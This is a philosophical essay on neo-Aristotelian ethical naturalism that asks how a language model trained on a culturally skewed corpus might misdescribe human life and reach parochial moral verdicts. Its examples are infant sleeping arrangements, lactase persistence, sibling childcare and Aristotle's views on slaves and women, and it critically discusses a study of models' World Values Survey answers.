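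Lott thinks the wise are the best informants about the human life form. According to Moosavi's *Neo-Aristotelian Naturalism and the Evolutionary Objection*, Lott argues that human beings characteristically pursue their ends by practical reason, so nobody can understand their life form without knowing what makes an action justified. Virtuous people have this knowledge, which empirical science does not provide. Moosavi replies that science still matters to whether such a standard belongs to nature. Even if Lott is right about who knows, an AI would have to tell wise writers from merely confident ones, and it would have learned how from the same skewed texts and from the people who rated its answers.

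### The goat that hopped

Moosavi's more radical proposal is to judge living things without any general statements about their species. Her main example is a goat that the morphologist E. J. Slijper described in 1942. It was born without forelegs and learned to hop on its hind legs. As it grew, its hind limbs became larger, its spine curved and its neck thickened. It lived for a year and died in an accident unrelated to its condition.

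Since goats have four legs, the usual account makes this two-legged goat defective, however well it moves. Weakening the judgment to "goats have at least two legs" doesn't help, because then an ordinary goat that lost two legs would count as sound. We could recognize the two-legged goat as a new type, but a single animal gives us no pattern from which to describe one. Moosavi concludes that the standard should come from how the individual itself works.

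Moosavi adapts Denis Walsh's account of purposes to explain when a trait is good in a living thing. Suppose two people come home from the market with sweet lemons. One found them by chance, and the other went to buy them. If the shopkeeper had kept the lemons out of sight, only the second would still have come home with some. We can recognize a purpose by this kind of persistence when circumstances change. For Moosavi, a trait is good in a living thing if it would serve some other good of that individual in this persistent way, and if something else good in the individual would work towards the trait in the same way. The explanation must not depend on anyone else's interests. The hopping goat's spine and hind limbs work together for moving on two legs, so having two legs is good in it. An injured tiger's body still works towards running, so its inability to run remains a defect. Moosavi suggests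 that deafness, too, need not be a defect in a person whose life is organized around signing.

This would lessen the dependence on a sample in one important respect. A girl raised by her grandmother among a dozen cousins would no longer have to match a model's general description of human children. The standard would be how well the parts of her own life support one another, regardless of how many novels depict families like hers.

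The skew would still affect the evidence, though. To apply Moosavi's test, we need to know what an individual would do in circumstances that may never arise. Slijper had a goat to examine, but an AI that knows the girl only from a few lines of text would have to guess how she would cope if her grandmother fell ill or the cousins moved away, based on what it had read about other children. It also could not use the proposal to answer a question about "people", because an account of one individual's good does not describe the species.

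Moosavi also acknowledges that her account, like Foot's, has to assume some goods before it can identify others. With the goat, we need only assume that moving about and staying alive are good. With human beings, the choice of goods matters much more. Suppose a woman has grown up in servitude and has fitted all her habits to keeping her master's favor. Those habits may work together as smoothly as the goat's spine and hind limbs, and they may persistently help to keep her alive. To say that something is still wrong, we would have to count freedom or self-respect among her goods from the start. An AI would have to get its list of goods mostly from its corpus.

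## What the mistake would be if humans live in many ways

Suppose a model writes that human infants sleep in their own rooms. We might object that it has mistaken one society for the whole species, but what this objection means depends on what humans are like.

Perhaps there is one human way for infants to sleep, and the model has described it wrongly. It would then have made the same kind of error as the jelly expert, who missed a definite fact. Or perhaps human beings have several sound ways of putting infants to bed, and the model has mistaken one of them for the only one. Its sentence would then be true of some families but false as a description of everyone. Or perhaps the human life form requires that somebody look after infants at night but doesn't determine which room they sleep in. The model would then have answered a question that has no answer, as it would if it wrote that human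 beings put the verb at the end of the sentence.

These mistakes need different fixes. If there is one human way of living, better evidence should bring the model's description closer to it. If there are several, the model has to learn what they are and when each occurs. If there is none, no corpus will contain it, and the model should stop writing sentences that claim to describe it.

### Caterpillars that match the season

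In *Getting On in a Varied World*, Chrisoula Andreou (2006) argues against Foot on the grounds that a species could have more than one sound type. Andreou imagines a species of flying insect, the bleekers, in which some individuals see far and others only near. Cues early in life start each bleeker developing in whichever way suits its surroundings, and the species could not survive without this flexibility. So a near-seeing bleeker's eyes are not defective, though it may still be true that all sound bleekers can see.

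Andreou's shumans are two-legged mammals that grow up just or unjust depending on early cues. Each sort of character suits the conditions that produce it, so an unjust shuman is not defective. Foot argued that human beings cannot get on without justice. Andreou asks how Foot can be sure that humans are not like shumans. Injustice may have a role in human life too, she replies, so it doesn't follow that injustice is a defect. She compares Foot's oversight to Aristotle's when he took women for defective men.

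Her real example, from the anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy, is a moth that produces two broods a year. The spring caterpillars eat catkins, the drooping flowers of the oak, and grow knobby and wrinkled like them. The summer caterpillars hatch after the catkins are gone, eat tough leaves, and grow to look like twigs. Experiments showed that what a caterpillar eats in its first three days determines which form it takes. A naturalist who collected only in spring would write that the caterpillar looks like a catkin, and might think the first twiglike one was deformed. If humans come in several types, none of them defective, a skewed corpus could mislead a model in the same way.

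The caterpillars are also a problem for Thompson's rule for combining judgments. If the natural history contains both "the caterpillar looks like a catkin" and "the caterpillar looks like a twig", the rule combines them into a caterpillar that looks like both at once. To avoid this, the naturalist has to add that the caterpillar looks like a catkin if it eats catkins and like a twig if it eats leaves. With these conditions, the natural history again gives one description of one kind of creature. The spring collector's mistake was to leave out a condition, and Foot's followers can accept all this without giving up much.

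They can't accept the shumans so easily. If a natural history included human beings growing up just in some conditions and unjust in others, it would no longer support the judgment that an unjust person is defective. But the evidence that humans are like shumans is much weaker than the evidence about caterpillars. Andreou cites Hrdy's suggestion that an infant with nobody to rely on may develop into what we call a sociopath because that path suits its situation, but leaves open whether this is true. She also cites Hrdy's work on mothers who neglect or kill infants of one sex, which in some conditions may leave them with more descendants. That would make the behavior sound if survival and reproduction were the whole human good, but Foot denied that they are. Andreou gives a good reason not to assume that there is only one sound type, but a weaker reason to think that any sound type is unjust.

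A model that learned to expect several types might still stop at two, such as the Western family and the traditional one. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science article on the acronym WEIRD warns researchers against this habit, comparing the division of societies into WEIRD and non-WEIRD to discovering penguins and then lumping cobras, robins, ticks and octopuses together as "non-penguins". But if every society is its own type, sorting societies into types no longer explains anything.

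### Whether anyone lives simply as a human

Some people deny that there is a human form to describe, and the article on human nature in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two very different grounds for denying it. One comes from biology, where a species is a branch of the tree of descent and an organism belongs to it because of its ancestry, whatever features it has. Evolution depends on variation among the members, so the philosopher of biology David Hull saw no reason to single out any one outcome of development as the normal one. This argument would remove both the cot and the human being's two legs from the natural history. Thompson can answer part of it, since his judgments about a species can be true even if some members lack the feature described.

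The other ground bears more directly on cots. Clifford Geertz, an anthropologist, and Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher, questioned whether there is such a thing as living simply as a human being, rather than as a human being in a particular time and place. Everyone eats, but always according to some local idea of what counts as food. Someone who accepts this can keep hunger and two legs in the natural history and deny only that it includes a human way of dining. A model's account of how "people" live would then be a fiction wherever it went into such detail, even if it were averaged over every society on earth.

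Thompson counts the power to learn a language as part of human natural history, but not Finnish or any other particular language. There can therefore be a human form at a general level even if there is none at a more detailed level, and part of the general form may be the ability to learn the details.

### A species that learns how to live

Joseph Henrich, who helped introduce the acronym WEIRD, calls humans a "cultural species". On this view, humans live by learning the local way of life, so a natural history that left out the variation in those ways of life would be incomplete.

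The Stanford Encyclopedia article describes some biological support for this idea. A human newborn is helpless, and its brain, less than 30% of adult size, keeps growing at the fetal rate for another year. Its sense organs already work, which is unusual in such a helpless animal, so much of this growth happens while it watches and listens to other people. The zoologist Adolf Portmann called the care it needs a "social uterus". Anthropologists trace the pattern back about 1.5 million years to *Homo erectus*. The philosopher Kim Sterelny warns, however, that it is hard to single out one trait that made humans so flexible.

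"The human child learns to live as the people around it live" has the form of a natural-historical judgment, and it helps explain others, such as that humans have a long childhood. It has the same role as the clause about food in the caterpillar's natural history. But the caterpillar can develop in only two ways, and it inherits the program for both. A child can take up a custom that nobody followed a century ago, so no list of the ways a child might turn out could be complete.

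A follower of Foot would find this view too tolerant. Children learn to feud and to despise their neighbors as readily as they learn songs, so the fact that humans learn local ways doesn't show which ways are sound.

### "Specialization in human possibilities"

Bernard Williams doubted that any study of human nature could settle this. In a 1985 passage quoted in Matthew Congdon's *Changing Our Nature* (2023), he compares Aristotle's list of virtues with any list that people might draw up now, and remarks on how much pictures of a proper human life can differ. He adds that there are many forms of human excellence and they will not all fit together, so any definite ethical outlook represents "some kind of specialization in human possibilities". He found it hard to believe that human beings have a nature that timelessly demands one particular kind of life.

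If Williams is right, there is a deeper problem than the skew in the corpus. Training a model on a perfect sample of humanity would expose it to more possibilities and make it harder to excuse presenting one of them as the whole. But the model still couldn't determine from those possibilities which specialization to recommend.

Congdon objects to the word "timelessly". Foot wrote that a natural history is the truth about a species at a given time, and her logic doesn't require the species to stay the same. Promising matters because people need to rely on one another and to provide for their children. These needs could have developed gradually and still bind everyone who has them now. This qualifies the idea that a forager who lived 20,000 years ago is as good an example of the human life form as an accountant alive today. In any respect that has changed since, the forager may be an example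 of what human beings used to be.

Congdon also argues that people can change parts of their life form by finding words for them. Naming the microbiome did not change the microbes in the human gut, but people who learn to tell resentment from annoyance, or who coin the term "sexual harassment", may come to feel and expect different things. The new words also have to fit something that was already there. Congdon follows the philosopher Charles Taylor in calling this articulation. If Congdon is right, a model's mistaken description of human beings might even become more accurate over time, as people who consult it start to understand their own lives in its terms. This is speculative, but it suggests that a description could do harm before anyone draws a moral judgment from it.

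Congdon's reply deals better with change over time than with the differences between people alive now, which also troubled Williams. He asks why we should still speak of one human life form if cultures articulate human life in different ways. He answers that people from different cultures can still appeal to needs they share, and that they partly create their unity by doing so. That seems fair, but it makes the single human life form partly something to hope for, and a model can't find it already complete in any body of text.

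In *Non-Relative Virtues*, Martha Nussbaum (1987) proposes a structure for such a conversation. She observes that Aristotle introduces each virtue by naming a sphere of life in which everyone has to act somehow, such as the fear of death, bodily appetites or the sharing of scarce goods. Courage then means responding well to the fear of serious harm, whatever that turns out to involve. Two societies with different ideas of courage are giving rival answers to the same question, just as people who attributed thunder to Zeus and people who explain it by physics have rival accounts of the same noise.

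Nussbaum concedes that the comparison with thunder is imperfect, because a shared problem can have more than one good solution. Inquiry might leave several acceptable accounts of a virtue, and a single account might take many local forms. The English and the ancient Athenians had different customs for visiting friends, and both may fit the same general account of friendship. But she doesn't accept every answer, and follows Aristotle in rejecting a law of the city of Cyme that convicted a man of murder if his accuser produced enough witnesses from the accuser's own family.

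On this scheme, a model could make the obvious mistake of writing one society's answer into the general account, or the less obvious one of putting a local question on the list. Nussbaum discusses the objection that generosity, as Aristotle understood it, depends on private property, so people without private property would never face the question it answers. A model might likewise assume that every human being has to choose a career or decide when to leave home. Nussbaum guards against this by basing her list on things like mortality, the body and early infancy, writing that all humans "begin as hungry babies". She grants that culture shapes even hunger and the fear of death, but thinks people's experiences overlap enough to give them a starting point.

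### Where infants sleep

The part of a sleeping infant's natural history that all humans share is short. An infant can't feed itself, keep itself safe or go and find help, so someone has to look after it through the night, but people do this in different ways.

The best-known cross-cultural figures come from Barry and Paxson (1986), in *STDS02.COD*, which gives numerical codes for what ethnographers recorded about infancy in 186 societies that anthropologists had chosen to represent the range of known cultures. The codes show where the infant slept in 173 of these societies.

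| Where the infant sleeps | Societies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| In the mother's bed | 76 | 44% |
| In the mother's room, but not in her bed | 42 | 24% |
| In the parents' room, beds not specified | 55 | 32% |
| In a different room from both parents | 0 | 0% |

The zero is striking, but it comes from a count of societies, not babies, so a band of a few hundred people has the same weight as a kingdom of millions. Most of the societies were small and had no industry, and in many of them families presumably had only one room to sleep in.

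Studies of particular places show how much two societies can differ. In *Cultural Variation in Infants' Sleeping Arrangements*, Morelli, Rogoff and colleagues compared Highland Mayan families with middle-class families in the United States. All 14 Mayan children slept in their mothers' beds into toddlerhood. None of the 18 American infants regularly did so as newborns. Fifteen slept near their mothers at first, but most of these moved to a separate room between three and six months of age.

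Rich countries also differ from one another in where infants sleep. *Breastfeeding and Sleeping Patterns Among 6–12-Month-Old Infants in Norway* reports that 52.2% of infants shared a bed with a parent, 30.2% shared only the room, and 17.6% slept in their own room. In a review, *Infant Care Practices, Caregiver Awareness of Safe Sleep Advice*, the share of infants sleeping alone in a room ranged from 0 to 57% across the 38 papers that reported it. *Mother–Infant Co-Sleeping and Maternally Reported Infant Breathing Distress* reports that bed-sharing is routine in at least half of households in North America and Western Europe, although some health authorities there discourage it. A model that learned about infants from official advice and nursery catalogues might therefore describe even the societies that produced them poorly.

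One might conclude that there is a single human way after all, and that some Western parents have departed from it. *Shining evolutionary light on human sleep and sleep disorders* calls it radically novel for young children even to have the option of sleeping apart from their caregivers. Boyden, Pott and Starks (2018), in *An evolutionary perspective on night terrors*, go further and suggest that night terrors, in which a young child screams in its sleep and nobody can console it, are an extreme response to sleeping alone. Their only direct evidence is that Starks's three-year-old stopped having night terrors when Starks began sleeping beside him.

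Boyden and colleagues also cite research in which children who had slept with their parents were less dependent on them than other children were. Defenders of separate rooms who think sleeping apart makes children self-reliant would predict the opposite, but families who share beds may differ from other families in many ways. *Troubled sleep* compares ten of the countries in an international survey of parents. The five Western countries had distinctive sleeping arrangements, but parents there did not report unusually many or unusually few sleep problems, so the figures give little support to either side.

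There is good evidence so far that infants need someone close by at night, but much weaker evidence that sleeping in a cot departs from the human life form. A developer who changed the model's default to "human infants sleep in their mothers' beds" would be replacing one local practice with another, though a much more widespread one. The new default could also be dangerous as advice. The American Academy of Pediatrics recommends that infants share their parents' room but not their bed, because it links bed-sharing with deaths during sleep.

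A third level of description is how parents come to do one thing or the other. The Mayan parents in Morelli's study explained their practice by the value of closeness, and the Americans explained theirs by independence. But parents do not simply put their values into practice. In *Infant sleeping arrangements and cultural values among contemporary Japanese mothers*, 39% of the mothers expressed only values that the study associates with modern urban society, yet only 8% had the sleeping arrangement that goes with those values. Small homes, habit or a grandmother's advice might explain the gap.

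A skewed corpus does little harm to the most general statements, because wherever people write about infants they describe someone looking after them. We should be more careful when a general statement contains a number. Agar (2025), in *Preschool sleep recommendations are WEIRD*, points out that our knowledge of children's sleep needs comes mostly from North America, Western Europe, Australia and New Zealand, even though the official guidance that children aged three to five should sleep for 10 to 13 hours sounds like plain physiology.

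The skew does the most damage to descriptions of where infants sleep, because this varies so much and a single generic sentence can hide the variation. In describing how parents learn, a model might overstate the role of clinics and parenting books and understate that of aunts, because clinics and publishers produce more text, but it could still correctly say that parents learn what to do from other people. That general point is useful because a model could use it to predict that infants sleep differently elsewhere.

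### Who can drink milk

Human bodies vary as well as human customs, and milk digestion is one example. Except for those with a very rare disorder, all infants make lactase, an enzyme that breaks down lactose, the sugar in milk. Most people, like most other mammals, make much less of it after early childhood, and a large glass of milk may then give them cramps. A minority of adults keep making it, including most northern Europeans and many people from herding populations in Africa, the Middle East and South Asia.

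Much European writing treats the ability to digest milk in adulthood as the default, though only a minority of adults have it. The ability needs no special name, but the lack of it is called "lactose intolerance", which sounds like an illness. A model that followed this usage might write that adult humans digest milk, and infer that most adults have something wrong with them.

On Foot's account most adults could be defective, just as every living Asian elephant could be missing a leg, so the fact that most adults stop making lactase doesn't show that they are sound. The better reply is that the need for lactase depends on how people live. An infant lives on milk and needs the enzyme to digest it. An adult in a society without herds doesn't need it, and is no worse off without it than human beings are for being unable to hunt in the dark like an owl. Among herders who depend on milk, an adult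 who keeps making lactase has an advantage. A natural history that included these conditions could count both kinds of adult as sound.

This looks like the caterpillar case, except that the difference depends mainly on inherited DNA variants near the lactase gene rather than on an early cue. Different variants have this effect in Europe and East Africa. If a Danish couple adopted a baby from southern China, the child would probably sleep wherever Danish babies sleep, but would not acquire the ability most Danes have to digest lactose as adults.

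Learning still played a part, because digesting milk in adulthood was of little use until people learned to keep animals for milk. The variants became common only within the last 10,000 years or so. "Adult human beings do not digest milk" may once have been a true natural-historical judgment, but it now needs a condition. So Congdon's point that the life form has a history applies to bodies as well as to promises. Many people who lack the enzyme also live in societies that have learned to make yogurt and hard cheese, which contain less lactose than fresh milk.

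As with sleep, a skewed corpus is unlikely to mislead a model about infants, who all drink milk, and most likely to mislead it about what adults do. The model probably knows that lactase varies around the world, because textbooks explain it. It is more likely to make the mistake when nobody asks about lactase, for example by including a daily glass of milk in a meal plan for "healthy adults".

Nussbaum's essay contains a related slip. To show how much human beings have in common, she quotes the nutritionist C. Gopalan's statement that there are no known ethnic differences in how people metabolize nutrients. This is false as a general claim, because populations differ in their ability to digest lactose, as researchers had known since the 1960s. But Gopalan was writing about undernutrition, and he meant that Africans and Asians use calories and protein just as Europeans do. A model that had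 learned to predict differences everywhere might miss this and treat it as true that people in poor countries can manage on less food.

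## From a wrong description of humans to a parochial moral judgment

A mistaken description of how people live can turn into a moral judgment. Suppose a woman goes out to weed a field and leaves her ten-month-old son with his eight-year-old sister. A teacher asks a language model whether the mother is neglecting the boy, but doesn't mention where the family lives. In many farming and herding societies the arrangement is ordinary, and girls of that age carry, feed and soothe babies for much of the day. In an American suburb, a neighbor might report the mother to the authorities.

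### The case against the mother

On Foot's account, an argument that the mother is at fault would go like this:

1. Human parents look after their infants themselves or leave them with another adult.
2. They do this so that the infants eat, stay safe and learn to talk.
3. So a human parent who leaves an infant with anyone else is defective in that respect.
4. This woman is a human parent, and she has left her infant with an eight-year-old.
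5. So she is defective in that respect.

Step 1 has the form "humans characteristically do F", and step 2 ties F to a human need. Step 3 turns this natural history into a standard. Steps 4 and 5 apply the standard to one woman, much as "the Asian elephant has four legs" led to a judgment about three-legged Annie.

The skewed description enters at step 1, which presents the way some societies care for children as the way all humans do. The model may have every fact about this household right and reason correctly, but it will still reach a bad verdict because step 1 is wrong. Step 2 makes the mistake harder to notice because its explanation sounds right. Adults who look after babies do have these aims, but the fact that an adult can meet an infant's needs doesn't show that only an adult can.

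Suppose we replace step 1 with a better description, "human parents leave their infants only with someone who can keep them safe". The argument now depends on facts that the first version made irrelevant, such as whether the mother can hear a cry from the field, how long she stays away, whether there is an open fire or a well, and what the girl does when the baby chokes. Only some households would pass this test. The mother may still be at fault, but the teacher needs to learn these facts before judging her.

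Even a sound argument for step 5 would not show that she is to blame, because Foot locates vice in the will. A mother who leaves the baby because the family will go hungry if nobody weeds the field may be acting on his needs as well as she can. Calling her neglectful requires a further premise about her reasons. If the model has learned that decent parents never leave a baby this way, it will probably supply the premise that she doesn't care.

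Step 1 also blurs Thompson's distinction between bad manners and injustice. A mother who hands her baby to a child may break a local convention about what mothers do, but under step 1 this counts as a failure as a human being.

Step 2 may also give step 1 little support, because the opposite trait may be useful too, as Andreou argued about injustice. Foot says in passing that a lioness who fails to feed her cub or teach it to hunt is defective. In *Getting On in a Varied World*, Andreou considers this rash, because mothers in many species ration their care. The ornithologist David Lack found that a bird that tries to raise every egg doesn't always raise the most chicks. A parent bird may also drive a predator from the nest and then do nothing while an older chick kills the youngest.

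So feeding the young serves a need, and sometimes withholding food does too. This matters less if, as Foot held, the human good includes more than survival and reproduction. But we still can't conclude from a practice's usefulness that people who do otherwise are defective without asking what their practice is for.

### Aristotle's slaves and women

Aristotle, whose ethics Foot and Hursthouse set out to revive, made two notorious judgments of this kind, one of them about slavery. His *Politics*, in the translation reproduced by House Divided, a history project at Dickinson College, defines a natural slave as someone who shares in reason "enough to apprehend, but not to have" it. He thought such people were better off under a master. According to 1000-Word Philosophy's *Aristotle's Defense of Slavery* (2019), he knew that others thought only law makes one person a slave and another free, but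 he called it "not difficult" to show that natural slaves exist. He argued partly from the claim that nature tends to make slaves' bodies strong enough for necessary work and free people's bodies useless for it.

His argument has the same steps: human beings guide their lives by reason in order to live well, this man cannot guide his life by reason, so he is defective. Foot could accept the general premises, and the worst mistake is in the description of the individual. People who carry loads all day grow strong, and people who must obey orders have few chances to show that they can plan. An observer in a slave-owning city could easily mistake these effects of slavery for a justification of it. Also, "someone else may own him" does not follow from "he is defective", since none of Thompson's five types of judgment concerns what others may do to a defective creature.

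Aristotle's general premise about women is wrong. A passage from the *Generation of Animals*, quoted in Sententiae Antiquae's *Male, Female and Monstrosity in Aristotle* (2018), describes the female as "like a deformity of the male". Another English version, *On the Generation of Animals*, uses "mutilated" instead of "deformed" and compares the birth of daughters to the way mutilated parents sometimes have mutilated young and sometimes don't.

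*Passive and Deformed* disputes both words. It points out that the medieval translator William of Moerbeke chose a Latin term that primarily means "orphaned" and hence "lacking", which could describe a child born blind without calling the child deformed. It also notes that Aristotle usually wrote "female and male", an order that recent English translators have reversed. People who read him only in English may therefore blame him for a little more than he wrote. But even on the milder reading, he describes the female by what she lacks compared with the male, so the male body remains the standard.

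Andreou traces this to Aristotle's failure to consider that a species may have more than one sound physical type. If the natural history of the human body describes a man's body, every woman will count as defective, however carefully the naturalist examines her.

In *AI Ethics with Aristotle* (Ober and Tasioulas, 2024), Josiah Ober and John Tasioulas call Aristotle's views on slavery and women "grotesquely mistaken" but argue that they don't invalidate his general framework. That is fair, because a false premise doesn't discredit a form of argument. But they also note that Aristotle always began from widely held opinions, and this method probably helped introduce the false premises, since he lived in a society of slave-owning men. A language model similarly begins from the opinions common in its training data. Aristotle's case also suggests that encountering a dissenting view is not enough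 to correct a false premise. He had heard the argument that slavery rests on law alone, but he treated it as an objection to answer rather than as a reason to look again at the people he was describing.

### Four ends and a rational way

Hursthouse would reject step 1. Settegast's *Good Reasons and Natural Ends* explains that Hursthouse evaluates a living thing by how well its features serve the natural ends of its kind. Plants have two ends, their own survival and the continuance of their species. Animals that can feel have a third, the enjoyments and freedom from pain characteristic of their species. Social animals have a fourth, the good functioning of the group, and human beings have all four. A good trait has to fit with all of these ends together.

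Reason changes how human beings pursue these ends. Wolves all hunt and raise cubs in much the same way, but people can ask whether they have good reason to go on as they do, and then do something else. Hursthouse therefore thinks it hopeless to list, beyond a few commonplaces, how human beings characteristically bring up their young. She thinks their characteristic way of living is a "rational way", which she defines as "any way that we can rightly see as good". A survey of habits cannot establish what people *rightly* see as good, and she denies that "observation or statistical analysis" could discover the facts about human life that ethics needs.

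On this view, the teacher's question becomes whether leaving the baby with his sister serves the four ends together, and whether the family has good reason to do it. The baby has to survive and not suffer. His sister's enjoyments count too, and so does the household's need for a harvest. How most families arrange childcare doesn't matter. This view is a real improvement on the argument from custom, and a model that used it would have no reason to penalize the mother for being unusual.

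The model runs into trouble when it has to determine what each end requires. Duclos (2013), in *Virtue Ethics and Action Guidance*, objects that the ends are too general to guide anyone until a culture specifies what they involve. Young men of the Crow, a Native American people, used to spend several days alone in the wilderness without food, waiting for the Great Spirit to reach them in a dream. An American town that asked this of its teenagers today would face accusations of child abuse. Yet the same town lets them play football and wrestle, knowing they may get hurt, and Duclos thinks the Crow would have found it strange to put children through such pain merely for sport. Both peoples could agree that the young should have "characteristic freedom from pain" but disagree about which pains are characteristic.

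Duclos makes a similar point about virtues. A Crow man once knew what to do when told to "do the courageous thing", because courage included stealing an enemy's horse and planting a ceremonial stick in the battlefield and defending it to the death. After the government moved the Crow to a reservation, stealing a horse was just a crime, and the same advice was little help to him. Duclos concludes that Hursthouse can escape relativism only by making the virtues too abstract to use.

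This goes a little too far. Duclos grants that some limits hold in every culture, such as not eating arsenic, and leaving a baby to crawl beside an open well fails the test of survival anywhere. But the four ends leave a wide middle range undecided, including whether minding a baby all afternoon is a burden that an eight-year-old should be free from or an ordinary part of childhood, like football practice. A model will tend to answer from the childhoods described most in its training data. The skew from step 1 then carries over into how the model interprets words like "enjoyment" and "good functioning".

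### Descriptions that are already moral

Several of Foot's defenders would object that we don't first describe human beings neutrally and then work out what is good for them. Hacker-Wright (2021) interprets Foot as tying ethical judgment to our understanding of ourselves as rational animals. In another paper, Hacker-Wright argues that the case for justice need not rest on psychological findings about human happiness. If that is right, psychology's narrow samples can't undermine this case.

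In the mother's case, then, anyone who asserts step 1 as a truth about the human life form has already judged that infants ought to be in an adult's care. The description expresses the verdict against her in the language of natural history, so it gives that verdict no independent support. A large number of sentences about American nurseries would then be the wrong sort of evidence for the description.

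But a model learns its evaluations from the same corpus, where people praise, blame and give advice as well as describe, and from the raters who compare its answers. So on this reply, the danger comes from whose moral opinions the texts contain rather than whose lives they describe.

Thompson acknowledges the human version of this problem, since the judgments we use to tell a sound upbringing from a bad one come partly from our own upbringing. If a person's understanding has developed well, her judgments will be true of the human life form, but he adds that this would happen "improbably enough". A child who develops a bad judgment may later meet someone harmed by it, while a model in training has access only to what such people wrote, if they wrote anything.

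In some ways the danger is worse when the error is in a moral judgment rather than a factual description. An observer can check a factual claim about sibling care by finding out how the babies fare, but it is harder to know what evidence would count against a moral judgment that was never supposed to rest on such facts. Hursthouse runs into this difficulty with history. According to Settegast, she gives the record of human misery little weight as evidence that people cannot flourish, because we read history in the light of what we already believe about human life. Discounting history for that reason protects her view from bad evidence, but it also gives the view some protection from good evidence.

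Jordan (2016), in *Ethical Naturalism and the Justification of Claims about Human Form*, also sees a weakness here. On his reading, Thompson and Hacker-Wright defend Foot by letting her rely on moral norms that have no further ground. Jordan thinks her followers owe an account of what could justify our confidence in such norms, and he offers one in which beliefs support one another. Hursthouse makes a similar proposal, using Otto Neurath's image of sailors who replace the planks of their ship one at a time while at sea. She thinks gradual repairs could eventually produce a completely new outlook.

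People can reasonably hope to correct their moral beliefs from within, since they have often given up convictions that their grandparents held firmly. A model whose beliefs come mostly from one group of societies has less reason for this hope, because a society's practices usually fit together and may all seem sound from the inside. Correction would have to start with an objection from elsewhere.

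### Western answers and human rights

Most of the evidence on models' moral verdicts comes from surveys and stock dilemmas, not from cases like the mother's. In the study of manners in 90 societies, models judged everyday behavior more harshly than people did. Vida, Damken and Lauscher (2024) gave five models dilemmas in several languages from the Moral Machine, an experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare. According to *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025), the models' preferences differed from people's, and a single model's preferences also differed between languages. If the verdict on the mother varied in this way, it would depend partly on the language the teacher wrote in.

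Zhou and colleagues then asked whether less Western answers are better. They gave five models questions from the World Values Survey and compared the answers with those of people in 66 countries. For each model, they ranked the countries by how closely people's answers matched the model's, then measured how well this ranking agreed with rankings for each letter of WEIRD, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. Three models also checked each answer against a human rights charter, and an answer counted as a violation if at least two of them judged that it broke an article. The table gives the agreement score for "Western" and the percentage of answers that violated each charter.

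| Model | Western | Universal Declaration | Southeast Asian charter | Arab charter | African charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.28 | 13.9 | 16.7 | 13.0 | 15.3 |
| GPT-4 | 0.25 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 10.8 | 13.1 |
| Llama-3 | 0.23 | 14.7 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 16.2 |
| Qwen | 0.14 | 14.0 | 13.7 | 15.4 | 15.6 |
| BLOOM | 0.11 | 15.6 | 14.2 | 12.3 | 15.2 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that models less aligned with WEIRD values were 2 to 4 percentage points more likely to violate human rights, and that wider cultural representation brings a greater risk of discriminatory beliefs. The results under the Universal Declaration of Human Rights fit this fairly well. In eight of the ten possible pairs of the five models, the less Western model has more violations. But this is true of only five pairs under the Arab charter, five under the African charter and four under the Southeast Asian one, which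 is about what we would expect if there were no connection. GPT-4 did best under all four charters, although it was nearly as Western as GPT-3.5, so something besides culture, such as its later training, must matter too.

The judges weren't accurate enough to measure such small gaps well. When two of the researchers classified 150 answers by hand, with an expert to settle their disagreements, the judges matched them 91% of the time. If about 14% of the answers were violations, calling none of them violations would have been right about 86% of the time. The judges also flagged some answers that only reported abuses. GPT-4 and BLOOM were marked down on political rights for answering that a country's elections "fairly often" exclude opposition candidates, though reporting an abuse doesn't imply approving of it.

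GPT-3.5, the model whose answers were closest overall to those of Western countries, agreed that a man should know where his wife or girlfriend is all the time, that men should be the ones to provide for the family, and that it is a woman's responsibility to avoid getting pregnant. A model can evidently resemble rich democracies on average and still repeat beliefs that many people there reject.

Llama-3 and BLOOM agreed that a man who cannot father children is not a real man. Foot and Hursthouse can explain how this judgment of natural defect goes wrong. Infertility is at most a bodily defect, and Hursthouse excludes bodily health from the ethical evaluation of a person, so a man's infertility does not show whether he is a good human being.

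All five models are old, so we can't infer from these results how today's models would answer. But the results do show why closeness to Western opinion is a poor measure of moral error. One survey question asked whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife. GPT-3.5 rightly chose "never", as did 91% of New Zealanders but only 23% of people in Tajikistan.

### Where a norm comes from

A standard can come from one society without being parochial. In the late 1960s, doctors working in Dhaka and Calcutta showed that a drink of water, sugar and salts could save patients dehydrated by cholera. The drink works for people elsewhere too, because its effect doesn't depend on the patient being Bengali.

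Moral norms are harder to test than a drink, but we can ask a similar question about them. If the reason behind a norm is a need that people have everywhere, the norm may hold everywhere, no matter who first wrote it down. A beating causes pain and fear in Tajikistan as it does in New Zealand. Ober and Tasioulas similarly base human rights on universal human interests, which they understand as elements of any human being's flourishing. They still expect different societies, such as a more pastoral one and a more technological one, to specify the common good in quite different ways.

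A model might hold a sound norm for a poor reason. If it rejects wife-beating only because most of its training text condemns it, the model is right partly by luck, and the same process could have given it a wrong answer. To tell whether a verdict is parochial, we therefore have to examine what supports it in each case. Its origin can at most give us reason to check.

Wide acceptance doesn't settle the matter either. Many ancient societies kept slaves. In the passage of the *Politics* about natural slaves, Aristotle says that the rule of male over female "extends to all mankind". He was trying to state a human standard, and many people in other societies would have agreed with him.

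The same question can separate the norms in the mother's case. "Someone who can deal with danger should be near a baby" holds because infants are helpless, so it applies to her wherever she lives. "No child under twelve should look after a baby" depends partly on stoves, traffic, neighbors who are strangers, and children who have had no practice. That rule may make sense in Chicago but be pointless in a village where six adults are within earshot.

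### Excusing a practice because it is local

A developer who corrected only parochial judgments could push a model into the opposite mistake. The model might reason that the mother has done nothing wrong because people in her society leave babies with older children, which lets parents work. That conclusion could be false even if the premises are true. Her daughter may have left school to look after the baby, or the field may be an hour's walk away. Knowing the custom can establish that the arrangement isn't a sign of indifference, but not that this baby is safe or that caring for him isn't too great a burden on his sister.

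A case in Andreou's article shows how bad this kind of excuse can be. Taken from Hrdy's work on parents who favor sons, it describes a five-month-old girl dying of malnutrition beside her plump, healthy twin brother. Where such neglect is customary and leaves parents with more descendants, an inquirer who asked only whether a practice was customary and served a purpose would have to call it sound.

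Hursthouse's ends give a better answer, because the girl's pain and death count against the practice under two of them. The good of the group alone doesn't protect her, since a village can run smoothly while it starves some of its daughters. To explain what is wrong with the practice, a model also needs the premise that the girl's life matters as much as her brother's, and it shouldn't abandon that premise because her neighbors have abandoned it.

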